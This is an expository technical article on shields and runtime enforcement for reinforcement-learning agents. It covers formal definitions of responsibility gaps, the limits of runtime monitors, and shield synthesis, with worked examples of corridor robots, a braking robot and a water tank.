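# Shields and runtime enforcement for learned agents: what they guarantee and who answers when they fail

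## What a responsibility guarantee is and why it fails for learned agents

A shield is software that checks each action an agent is about to take and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated rule. Engineers build shields mostly for learned agents, which choose actions using rules learned in training, not written by a programmer. Such agents drive cars, trade stocks and fly drones. When one of them does harm, people want to know whether anyone could have prevented it and who is responsible. One line of work in theoretical computer science treats these as nearly the same question, because it holds an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent could have prevented it. For some systems of several agents, designers can use that idea to prove, before the system runs, that someone will be responsible for every harmful outcome. Designers often can't prove this for learned agents, and many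 use shields instead.

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a reward and an observation of the current state; over many episodes, the agent arrives at a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that usually maximises the expected reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In current systems the policy is usually a deep neural network, and nobody can simply read its weights to find out what the agent will do in a state it has not met.

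An agent can earn high reward and still be unsafe. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside a pool of lava. When trained without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

The classical way to establish safety is model checking. An engineer describes the system as states and transitions and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a collision never happens" or "the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%". An algorithm then works through the states to check whether the requirement holds. A responsibility guarantee is the same kind of result, but its requirement concerns who could have prevented a given outcome.

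### Counterfactual responsibility

The underlying principle is that a person is responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. Its best-known statement is in a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued against it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) turns the principle into a definition that an algorithm can check.

They model a joint decision as a tree of finite depth. At every node that is not a leaf, each agent picks an action, all at the same moment, and the combination determines the next node. (An agent with no say at some node simply has actions there that make no difference.) Each leaf carries one of two outcomes. For an agent *a* and an outcome *o*, let win(*a*, *o*) be the set of nodes from which *a* can force *o*. The set grows from the bottom of the tree upwards:

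- Put in every leaf whose outcome is *o*.
- Add any node at which *a* has an action that leads into the set whatever the other agents do, and repeat until no more nodes qualify.

An agent is responsible at a leaf if the path from the root to that leaf passes through a node from which the agent could have forced the opposite outcome. The tree is gap-free if every leaf has at least one responsible agent. A leaf with none is a responsibility gap. (Philosophers also use that phrase for harm done by a machine that is no moral agent at all, which is a separate problem.)

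Naumov and Tao's running example is the American procedure for launching Minuteman missiles. The President authorises a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country comes under attack and the President declines to strike back, nobody is responsible for the failure to strike. The President could not have forced a launch, since either officer could have refused to turn the key, and neither officer could have forced one either. So a procedure can ensure that someone is always responsible for one outcome while leaving nobody responsible for the other. For safety, someone must be responsible whenever the outcome is harmful.

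Gap-freeness is hard to achieve, and even ordinary systems can lack it. Naumov and Tao prove that it holds only if, on every path, some agent can at some point dictate the result.

### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots, A and B, meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Both swerve at the same moment, each to its own left or right. Because they face each other, they move to opposite sides of the corridor if both go left or both go right.

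| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves left** | pass | collision |
| **A swerves right** | collision | pass |

The tree has one decision node, the root, and four leaves. The set win(A, pass) contains the two leaves where the robots pass. It also contains the root only if A has an action that leads to one of those leaves whatever B does. A has no such action, because B may go right when A goes left, or left when A goes right, and either way they collide. The root is therefore not in win(A, pass) or, by symmetry, in win(B, pass). Since the root is the only decision node, no agent is responsible for a collision.

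The obvious fix is to let one robot go first. If A swerves and B watches before moving, B can always match A, so every collision is B's responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that traffic law does this with give-way signs. It also matters who goes first. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) examines a Montana clemency procedure that needs the consent of both a board and the governor, and shows that swapping the order of their decisions swaps their responsibilities.

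But the gap can remain even when agents act in sequence. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if the board and then the governor support clemency. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have said no, and the governor had no power to grant it after the board refused.

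Giving way also depends on what the second robot can perceive. Suppose B moves second but its camera misses A's swerve. By the definition above, B is still responsible because some action would have worked. Naumov and Tao reject that conclusion in a similar case, where a person draws straws without knowing which one is short. Roughly, they require the agent to know which action works, so a single action must work at all the nodes the agent cannot tell apart. B has no such action, so the responsibility gap returns.

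This definition may seem too strict, since both robots plainly contributed to the crash. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, study a weaker notion, passive responsibility, which holds the other side's choice fixed. Since B went right, A would have passed if it had also gone right, so A is responsible, and the same reasoning makes B responsible. They call this responsibility in a weak sense. Their stronger version requires that the agent had an alternative at least as good against everything the other side might have done. Neither robot had such an alternative, so again nobody is responsible. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility by the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint result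 by contribution.

These weaker notions are useful for dividing blame after a crash. With the strict notion, a designer can identify an agent that could have prevented the harm by itself at a known moment, and assign that agent the duty to do so.

Another way out is to consider higher-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov call an agent second-order responsible if it could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. In the death-row case the board qualifies, because supporting the petition would have left the governor responsible. They prove that when agents act once each, in order, someone is always responsible at some level. This doesn't help in the corridor case, where the robots move simultaneously. The gap there consists of exactly the two collisions, and since neither robot can guarantee avoiding a collision, neither can guarantee avoiding the gap.

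### Why the check fails before deployment

Learned agents may not behave as the tree describes. Suppose the designers impose a give-way rule, draw a tree in which B moves after seeing A's swerve, and prove that every collision in that tree has a responsible robot. If B's trained network starts to swerve before A has committed, or responds the same way to a left swerve and a right swerve, the designers have in effect deployed the simultaneous corridor, with its responsibility gap. To rule that out, somebody has to verify that the network's behavior matches the tree.

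Verifying a learned policy is hard, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The most mature tools check one step at a time. They take a region of inputs, such as all the lidar readings consistent with an obstacle straight ahead, and check whether any of them makes the network choose "forward". Even this is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A policy that passes at every step can still fail, because small errors can compound over a long run. Methods that check whole runs mostly assume that the engineer knows, or can accurately approximate, how the environment responds, but real systems meet disturbances and changing conditions. The joint space of states and actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

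One alternative to verifying the network itself is to verify a simpler model that imitates it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the networks of simulated drones that hunt targets together on a 20-by-20 grid, then ran a model checker on the trees. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, and the checker calculated a 0.3% probability of collision, under the 1% limit.

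Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound on the networks' true collision probability, equal to the verified probability plus the number of steps in a run times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They fall back on simulation, where the networks collided in 0.2% of runs. This is good evidence that collisions are rare when drones start at random positions, as they did in training, but Farooq and Iqbal exclude clustered or adversarial starts from their guarantee. The simulation results also aren't a proof about the deployed system, and they measure only how often drones collide, not who could have prevented a collision.

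Retraining can invalidate these guarantees, because a proof about one set of weights may not hold for the next. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) attaches a certificate to each verified property and steers retraining so that the new network is likely to preserve it, but someone still has to check that it did. Farooq and Iqbal's pipeline took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. That is short enough for a nightly job, but they expect to need a different decomposition beyond seven or eight drones.

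Suppose, generously, that the model is right and stays right. The responsibility check is still expensive. Jiang and Naumov study systems in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows all earlier moves. They describe the system compactly, by a logical formula γ that is true when the agents' actions respect the rule. Writing vᵢ for the action of agent i, the system is gap-free when

∀v₁ … ∀vₙ ( ¬γ → ⋁ᵢ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ ).

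A responsibility guarantee requires that for all combinations of actions that break the rule, there exists an agent with an action that would keep the rule for all choices the later agents could make. That pattern of "for all, there exists, for all" puts the problem of checking the guarantee in a class called Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete, which means that every other problem in the class translates efficiently into this one, so none of them is harder. Computer scientists expect Π₃-complete problems to be harder than NP problems such as solving a large sudoku, which have a single "there exists". Requiring exactly one responsible agent for each violation is stricter, yet checking it is only Π₂-complete, one level lower.

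Writing out the full tree avoids the alternation, and the check then takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. But twenty robots with two options each give a tree with about a million leaves, and forty give about a trillion. These are worst-case results, and the check may well be practical for small teams. They apply equally to hand-written agents, but with a learned agent the check must also be repeated whenever retraining changes the model.

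If the agents also see only part of the situation, remember everything they have seen and run indefinitely, there may be no algorithm. The standard language for such questions is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose formulas state that a team of agents has a strategy to enforce some condition. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) recounts that checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the model when the agents have full information. With imperfect information and perfect recall, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

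Dima and Ţiplea published the first full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). For any Turing machine (the standard abstract computer), they construct a game in which two agents can together avoid an error state for ever exactly when the machine never halts. Every other level of the game tree encodes the machine's tape, cell by cell. Neither agent can distinguish certain neighbouring branches, so each must act the same way in both, and this forces the pair to copy the machine's next step correctly. No algorithm can tell in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can tell in general whether the agents in such a game can avoid the error state.

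The proof requires infinite runs in which a team of two agents plays against a third. It does not apply to a single robot's options in a finite tree, so the corridor with the faulty camera remains easy to check. It matters for fleets that operate indefinitely with partial views, when we ask what several robots could have prevented together.

Some restrictions make the problem decidable again. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that it is decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows the same when the agents' memory is capped, which is arguably a better fit for a trained network of fixed size. Ferrando and Malvone offer a procedure for the general case, but it sometimes returns no verdict.

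### Constraining actions as they happen

Farooq and Iqbal recommend pairing their offline check with monitoring at runtime, and shielding also lets the monitor intervene. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a mechanism that monitors the actions a controller proposes and overrides them only when the run would otherwise be sure to violate the specification. The shield treats the policy as a black box, which makes it attractive for learned agents. Nobody has to establish what the network would do in every state, because the shield only has to check the current action. Könighofer and colleagues present the result as provable safety, during training as well as in deployment. The proof still depends on a specification and a model of the environment, both of which people have to write.

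## Deciding what can be enforced at runtime

A shield is built to enforce a specification, but some specifications cannot be enforced at runtime. An enforcement layer has access only to the run so far and the action the agent now proposes, not to the future or to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Computer security researchers worked out what such a component can enforce well before anyone shielded a neural network. Their results apply to learned agents because the results do not depend on how the monitored program chooses its actions.

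Enforcement here means stopping a violation before it happens. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes it from runtime verification, where a monitor only reports violations, and from runtime adaptation, where the monitor may let a violation occur and then limit its effects.

### Monitors that halt a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that check each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject a forbidden beginning even if some continuation would have put things right. And it must reject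 a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act at all. In symbols, if P is the set of permitted runs, then for every run σ

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P,

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ and τ is any continuation. Every forbidden run reaches a point after which nothing can repair it.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves permanently to "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor has no permitted transition and halts the program before the message goes out. Halting would be drastic for a car, but Schneider notes that replacing the bad step with an acceptable one doesn't materially change the theory.

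Suppose a delivery robot must eventually deliver its parcel. Even after wandering for an hour or a day, the robot has not broken this rule, because it could still deliver the parcel in the next minute. A monitor would never be justified in stepping in, and halting the robot would guarantee that the parcel never arrives. Requirements like this, which any finite run can be extended to satisfy, are called liveness properties.

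Adding a deadline can make a rule a safety property without making it enforceable. "Deliver within ten minutes of the request" is a safety property because nothing can undo a missed deadline, but a tick of the clock breaks the rule, and no monitor can block that. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Roughly, a rule is enforceable if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. Unlike the delivery deadline, a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure qualifies, because the monitor can refuse logins. When a finite automaton can express the rule, an algorithm can decide whether it is enforceable and, if so, construct the enforcer.

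In a system of several agents, the other agents' moves are like clock ticks, in that an enforcement layer can observe them but not block them. A layer installed on robot A can block A's swerve but not robot B's. That layer cannot enforce "no collision" in the corridor if A must swerve one way or the other, but it may be able to if A can also stop.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refine the division further. A monitor may be able to block an action but not produce it, as with sending an email, or add one but not remove it, as with a delay. Sorting an agent's actions this way is probably worthwhile before writing any specification.

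### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert others. They require an enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already satisfies the property unchanged, or at least equivalent.

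Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. A layer can be sound by blocking everything, provided that doing nothing is allowed, or transparent by blocking nothing. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may stop harmless runs. For shields, this is the problem of permissiveness.

Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties. Suppose a rule requires any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. The automaton withholds each action while signalling to the program that the action went through, and releases the whole sequence once the audit comes. If the audit never comes, nothing takes effect, which the rule permits. Databases handle transactions similarly. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this works for what they call renewal properties, where an infinite run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings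 are permitted. On a permitted run, the automaton therefore keeps getting chances to release what it has withheld.

The property "every task is eventually finished" can fall outside this class. Suppose a fleet starts job 2 before finishing job 1, starts job 3 before finishing job 2, and so on forever. It finishes every job, but once it has started, at least one job is always unfinished, so the automaton would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes.

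Withholding also works only for actions whose effects can wait. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. Similarly, a robot cannot reach the customer while a monitor is withholding its wheel commands. Builders of physical agents are therefore mostly limited to enforcing safety properties.

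### Two corridors with the same record

Could an enforcement layer guarantee that someone is responsible for every collision? In the original corridor, each robot can only swerve left or right, and nobody is responsible for a collision. In a variant, robot A can also stop, and robot B can get past A on either side when A is stopped.

| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves left** | pass | collision |
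| **A swerves right** | collision | pass |
| **A stops** | pass | pass |

In this stopping corridor, A is responsible for every collision, because it could have stopped and ensured a pass whatever B did. If A swerves left, B swerves right and they collide, the log is the same in both corridors, but A is responsible in the stopping corridor and nobody is responsible in the original one. A component that works from the log alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

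The example also proves that gap-freeness for collisions is not a property of single runs. If it were, there would be a test for individual runs that all of a system's runs pass exactly when the system is gap-free. The stopping corridor is gap-free for collisions, so all six of its runs would pass. The original corridor's four runs are among those six, so they would pass too, but the original corridor is not gap-free. Halting monitors, by Schneider's result, and edit automata enforce only properties of single runs, so neither can enforce gap-freeness.

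The proof works because removing runs can destroy gap-freeness. Blocking actions is a dependable way to enforce a safety property because removing runs never breaks one. A layer that disabled A's stop action would preserve every safety property and turn the stopping corridor into the original corridor.

Even a full list of possible runs may not determine who is responsible. If B watches A before moving, the same four pairs of swerves are possible as in the original corridor, but now B is responsible for any collision. The log would also have to record when each robot moved and what it could observe.

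### Requirements on sets of runs

Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A standard example from security is the requirement that a program's public output not leak a secret. Whether it does depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, and one run is not enough to determine this. In the corridor, gap-freeness for collisions requires that, for every run ending in a collision, some robot has an action such that every run containing that action ends in a pass.

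Enforcers exist for simpler patterns. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) handles rules that use only "for all", such as "any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs". When a known number of copies run side by side, the method turns the rule into a game against the environment and solves it in advance. The enforcer then takes over only when the system's next output would lead to a position from which the enforcer could no longer win.

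The enforcer was tested on Lamport's bakery protocol, which controls access to a shared resource. The rule was that if two processes swap roles, they must also swap their turns. On ten pairs of 10,000-step runs with the roles swapped, the enforcer intervened every time and took about 0.15 seconds per pair. But preparing the game took 313 seconds, and with more than two runs the construction had not finished after two hours.

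A deployed robot produces its runs one after another, with no known limit. Coenen and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no algorithm can decide in general whether a "for all" rule is enforceable. They offer a weaker guarantee that covers only the rest of the current session. Rules that require some run to exist generally cannot be enforced, because the missing run might still appear in a later session. Gap-freeness includes such a requirement.

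*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a similar obstacle for monitors that only report. For the corridor, this means that a thousand collisions in which A never stopped do not show that A was unable to stop, and ten successful stops do not show that stopping always works.

Their remedy is to let the monitor construct unobserved runs, using a function they call a generator. In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid to a secret target while an observer saw only which area of the grid it was in. The monitor had to detect whether the route leaked the target. With a generator that sampled other runs with the same public input, the monitor typically found a leak after observing one or two runs. Without a generator, it could need hundreds of runs, and it often found no leak before stopping at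 2,048.

Constructed runs also prevent false alarms. In tests on 30 small programs, a monitor limited to observed runs reported several false violations because the runs that would have satisfied the rule were possible but had not occurred. This is the same mistake as concluding that A couldn't stop because it never has.

This comes much closer to a counterfactual question, but the answer is only as reliable as the generator. Chalupa and colleagues show that a generator standing in for "there exists" must produce only runs the system could have, while one standing in for "for all" must produce every such run. To establish that A could have prevented a collision, the generator would need to produce a stop that A could have performed and every response B might have made, which requires an accurate model of both robots and the corridor. Even if the monitor correctly finds a responsibility gap,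 that does not change the system or give A a way to stop.

### Combining model checking with runtime monitoring

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) presents a two-stage procedure for reasoning about strategic ability. It starts from an ATL formula about what a team of agents can achieve, in the undecidable setting of imperfect information and perfect recall.

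Before the system runs, the procedure extracts parts of the model in which every agent has full information and model-checks pieces of the formula on them. It replaces the omitted states with a single dead-end state. If every basic statement is false in that state, anything the checker proves true also holds in the full model. If every basic statement is true in it, anything the checker proves false also fails in the full model.

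At runtime, the procedure treats the checked pieces as labels on states and deletes the remaining strategic operators, which mean "this team has a strategy to". This leaves an ordinary temporal formula, which a monitor checks against the actual run. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise.

Deleting the operators loses the information that responsibility depends on. Suppose the model checker cannot settle whether A can ensure a pass and leaves the whole question to the monitor. If the robots pass, the verdict is "true", but this shows only that A and B can pass if they cooperate. If they collide, the verdict is "false", which shows only that some of the robots' possible actions don't lead to a pass. Neither verdict shows whether A could have ensured a pass by itself. If the model checker proves the whole formula in advance,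 the result does hold for the named team, but the monitor contributes nothing.

In their soundness theorem, Ferrando and Malvone make the stronger claim that "false" means even all the agents together cannot reach the goal. The corridor is a counterexample, because one collision yields "false" although the robots would have passed if both had gone left. The lemma used to prove the theorem supports only the weaker reading.

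In experiments on 10,000 random models for each level of imperfect information, the tool returned "true" or "false" more than 80% of the time. These verdicts could help someone debug a fleet, but they are poor evidence about who could have prevented an accident.

### What a builder can enforce

The simplest substitute for gap-freeness is the absence of the harm itself. "The robots never collide" is a safety property, and if it holds in every run, there are no collisions and so none without a responsible agent. To enforce it, the layer must control enough of the actions. It often has to step in early, since a fast robot may be unable to avoid a crash several steps before impact. Computing a shield largely consists of finding out how early it must step in.

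Where the harm remains possible, a builder can require a recorded authorisation before any risky action. A two-state monitor can enforce this, as with the files and messages. If the harm can happen only through that action, whoever approved it could have prevented the harm by refusing, and is therefore responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense. This holds even if the approver could not tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, because refusing works in both cases, an option that someone drawing straws lacks. The argument fails when refusing can itself cause harm, as with a request to brake. The rule also covers only the routes to the risky action that its author has identified, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep in the system.

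A builder can also design the system so that one component always makes the final decision. Naumov and Tao describe a miniature Senate with two senators and a Vice President who votes only to break ties. After a tie, the Vice President is responsible for the result. If the senators agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have secured the opposite result alone. A component that arbitrates only when two agents disagree leaves the same gap in responsibility. To close that gap for harmful outcomes, the component needs an effective veto on every path to harm, including those on which the agents agree. How this affects the responsibility of the agents and their builders is a separate question. For the veto to be effective, in Schneider's terms, every relevant step must pass through the enforcer, and the monitored program must be unable to tamper with it.

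## Computing and installing a shield that rules out the bad state

Shields come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to get guarantees for circuits too complex for a model checker to verify. They attach a small extra circuit, the shield, which reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. An engineer then has to certify only the shield. Halting monitors and edit automata do not suit this job because a circuit must produce an output at every clock tick, so the shield cannot stop the circuit or delay its outputs until more is known.

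*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to learned agents. Its procedure computes which actions to permit in each state from a rule and a model of the environment.

### From a rule to an automaton

The designer writes the rule in a temporal logic, and a standard algorithm translates it into a safety automaton. The automaton follows the run step by step and moves to an error state at the first violation.

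Bloem and colleagues use the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A table of allowed outputs can enforce these two rules because each concerns a single moment. A third rule requires both roads to have red before green passes from one to the other. Enforcing it requires memory, so the automaton has three ordinary states: highway green, farm road green and both red. If the highway is green and the next output gives the farm road green, the automaton moves to the error state. The synthesis tool produced a shield from these rules in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needed only five memory elements and 41 logic gates.

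### Describing the environment

The automaton recognises a violation only when it happens. To prevent one, the shield also needs a model of the environment, supplied by the designer, that describes what can follow from each action.

The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, Könighofer and colleagues suggest omitting the temperature and the drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The agent learned from images of the whole screen, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board to make it surface before the oxygen ran out and to stop it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers.

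What remains in the model must be conservative, meaning that it has to include everything the real environment might do and may include more. It does not need probabilities. In another of their examples, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. In the model, an open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and between zero and one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

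The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the rules and the model together, and isn't itself written in the rules.

The algorithm combines the automaton and the model by pairing each state of one with each state of the other. For the water tank, this gives a game with 602 states. If the environment does something the model rules out, the shield wins the game. The guarantee therefore covers only environments that behave as the model allows.

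Somebody also has to connect the model to the real sensors. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software in which the user writes a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. A mistake in this function can undermine the shield as badly as a mistake in the model, because the shield would then look up the wrong state.

### Working backwards from the bad states

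The combined model is a game between the agent and its environment. The environment may make any move the model allows, and the agent wins if the run never enters a bad state. The algorithm finds the dangerous states, from which the environment can force a violation:

- Mark every bad state as dangerous.
- Add any state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a dangerous state. Repeat until no more states qualify.

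The remaining states form the winning region W. The shield permits an action *a* in state *s* if every reply *e* by the environment leads back into W:

permitted(s) = { a : next(s, a, e) ∈ W for every e }.

Every state in W has at least one such action, because the algorithm marks any state without one as dangerous. So if the model is right, a shielded agent that starts in W always has a permitted action. The whole calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

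Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that this shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment, behaving in a way the model allows, could then cause a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Such a shield can still be very restrictive, because the model may allow behaviour that rarely or never occurs.

In the stopping corridor, for example, a shield on A permits only stopping, because B may pick the wrong side whichever way A swerves. In the original corridor, where A cannot stop, the starting state is already dangerous.

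Computing the winning region is essentially the calculation that Naumov and Tao use for responsibility. Their set win(*a*, *o*) contains the positions from which agent *a* can force outcome *o*, and the winning region contains the states from which an agent can force the absence of harm. Computing a shield therefore also identifies the states from which the agent could have prevented the harm by itself.

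### A robot braking for a wall

Suppose a robot is *d* cells from a wall and moving at speed *v*, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it picks a new speed *v′* that differs from *v* by at most 1, and then moves *v′* cells. It crashes if *d* reaches 0. The floor is dry, so the robot always gets the speed it picks, and the environment has no moves of its own.

The algorithm starts with the crash states. The first round adds the states in which every available speed causes an immediate crash: one cell away at speed 2 or 3, and two cells away at speed 3. The second round adds three cells away at speed 3. The robot can then slow only to speed 2, which leaves it one cell away at speed 2, a state already marked dangerous. The third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

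A formula gives the same result. If the robot brakes as hard as it can from speed *v*, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells. A state is therefore winning when

d > v(v − 1)/2.

After picking *v′*, the robot will be d − v′ cells from the wall at speed *v′*. The shield permits *v′* if that state is winning, which means

d > v′(v′ + 1)/2.

At *d* = 5 and *v* = 2, the robot could pick speed 1, 2 or 3. These require *d* to exceed 1, 3 and 6 respectively, so the shield permits 1 and 2 and blocks 3. At speed 3 the robot would end up two cells from the wall and would crash even if it then slowed to 2.

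The complete shield fits in a small table of permitted speeds:

| Distance to wall | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 | Current speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 2–3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | none |
| 4–6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 7 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

In this example, a check has to look three steps ahead to catch every choice that makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose the robot is six cells from the wall at speed 2 and considers speed 3. It could move three cells, then two, and still be one cell from the wall, so a check that looks only two steps ahead would permit the choice. But the robot would then be moving at speed 2 and could not stop in time.

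Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is still useful when the full table would be too large. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield for a two-player version of the game *Snake* that assesses the options at the next crossing while the snake is still moving towards it. In the worst case, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second. In a similar setting, computing a complete table in advance for a horizon of ten steps had taken about six hours. However, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the guarantee covers only the steps within the horizon.

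The braking table assumes that the robot knows its distance from the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for agents that see only part of the situation. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the braking robot's sensor shows only that the wall is three to five cells away, then at speed 2 the shield permits only speed 1, because that is the only safe choice at three cells.

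A robot that never moves also satisfies the braking table. Carr and colleagues partly address this by having the shield block actions that lead to dead ends, from which the agent might never reach its goal. With this shield, an agent that keeps trying every permitted action in the states it revisits will reach the goal with probability 1, though there is no limit on how long that might take.

### Before or after the agent's choice

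A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. With the robot at d = 5 and v = 2, a pre-shield offers speeds 1 and 2, while a post-shield replaces a proposed speed of 3 with 1 or 2.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a pre-shield can be hard to add if no such version exists. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. This probably makes it the easier choice for an integrator who buys the agent from another firm.

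Post-shields complicate learning, though. Suppose a robot earns one point for each cell it crosses. It proposes speed 3, the shield substitutes speed 2, and the robot earns two points. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting those points to speed 2, the action the robot took. Otherwise the agent's estimates no longer match what its actions do.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options for what the agent should learn about speed 3. The agent can assign a penalty to the blocked proposal, and so learn to avoid it without ever hitting the wall. Or it can give the proposal the same two points. It may then keep proposing speed 3 indefinitely, which does no harm as long as the shield is there.

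They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The replacement is then closer to the agent's preference, and the agent can learn about several actions from a single step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. This is a single small experiment, but its result doesn't fully agree with the later advice to credit only the executed action.

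Does a shielded agent still converge on a good policy? The argument that it does treats the shield and the environment together as a new MDP. Any algorithm with a proof of convergence for MDPs then converges here too, on the best policy available under the shield. There are two main conditions:

- The shield must respond to the same situation in the same way throughout training, or at least with the same probabilities.
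- The agent must be able to observe everything that the shield's decisions depend on. For the braking robot, distance and speed are enough. For the water tank, the agent also needs to know how recently the valve moved.

Könighofer and colleagues also suggest shields that become more lenient as the agent improves. The convergence argument does not cover a shield while it is changing. Convergence proofs rarely apply to deep neural networks anyway, so experiments are a better guide to how these networks learn under a shield.

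### Choosing the fallback

A post-shield that blocks an action needs a rule for choosing the replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* mentions a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, and the permitted action that the agent values most. The last should change the agent's behaviour least.

For the braking robot, slowing down by 1 (or staying at rest) is always a valid replacement, because the winning region is exactly the set of states from which the hardest braking avoids the wall. Braking isn't a valid replacement for every agent, since a drone that stops in the path of another aircraft may still be hit.

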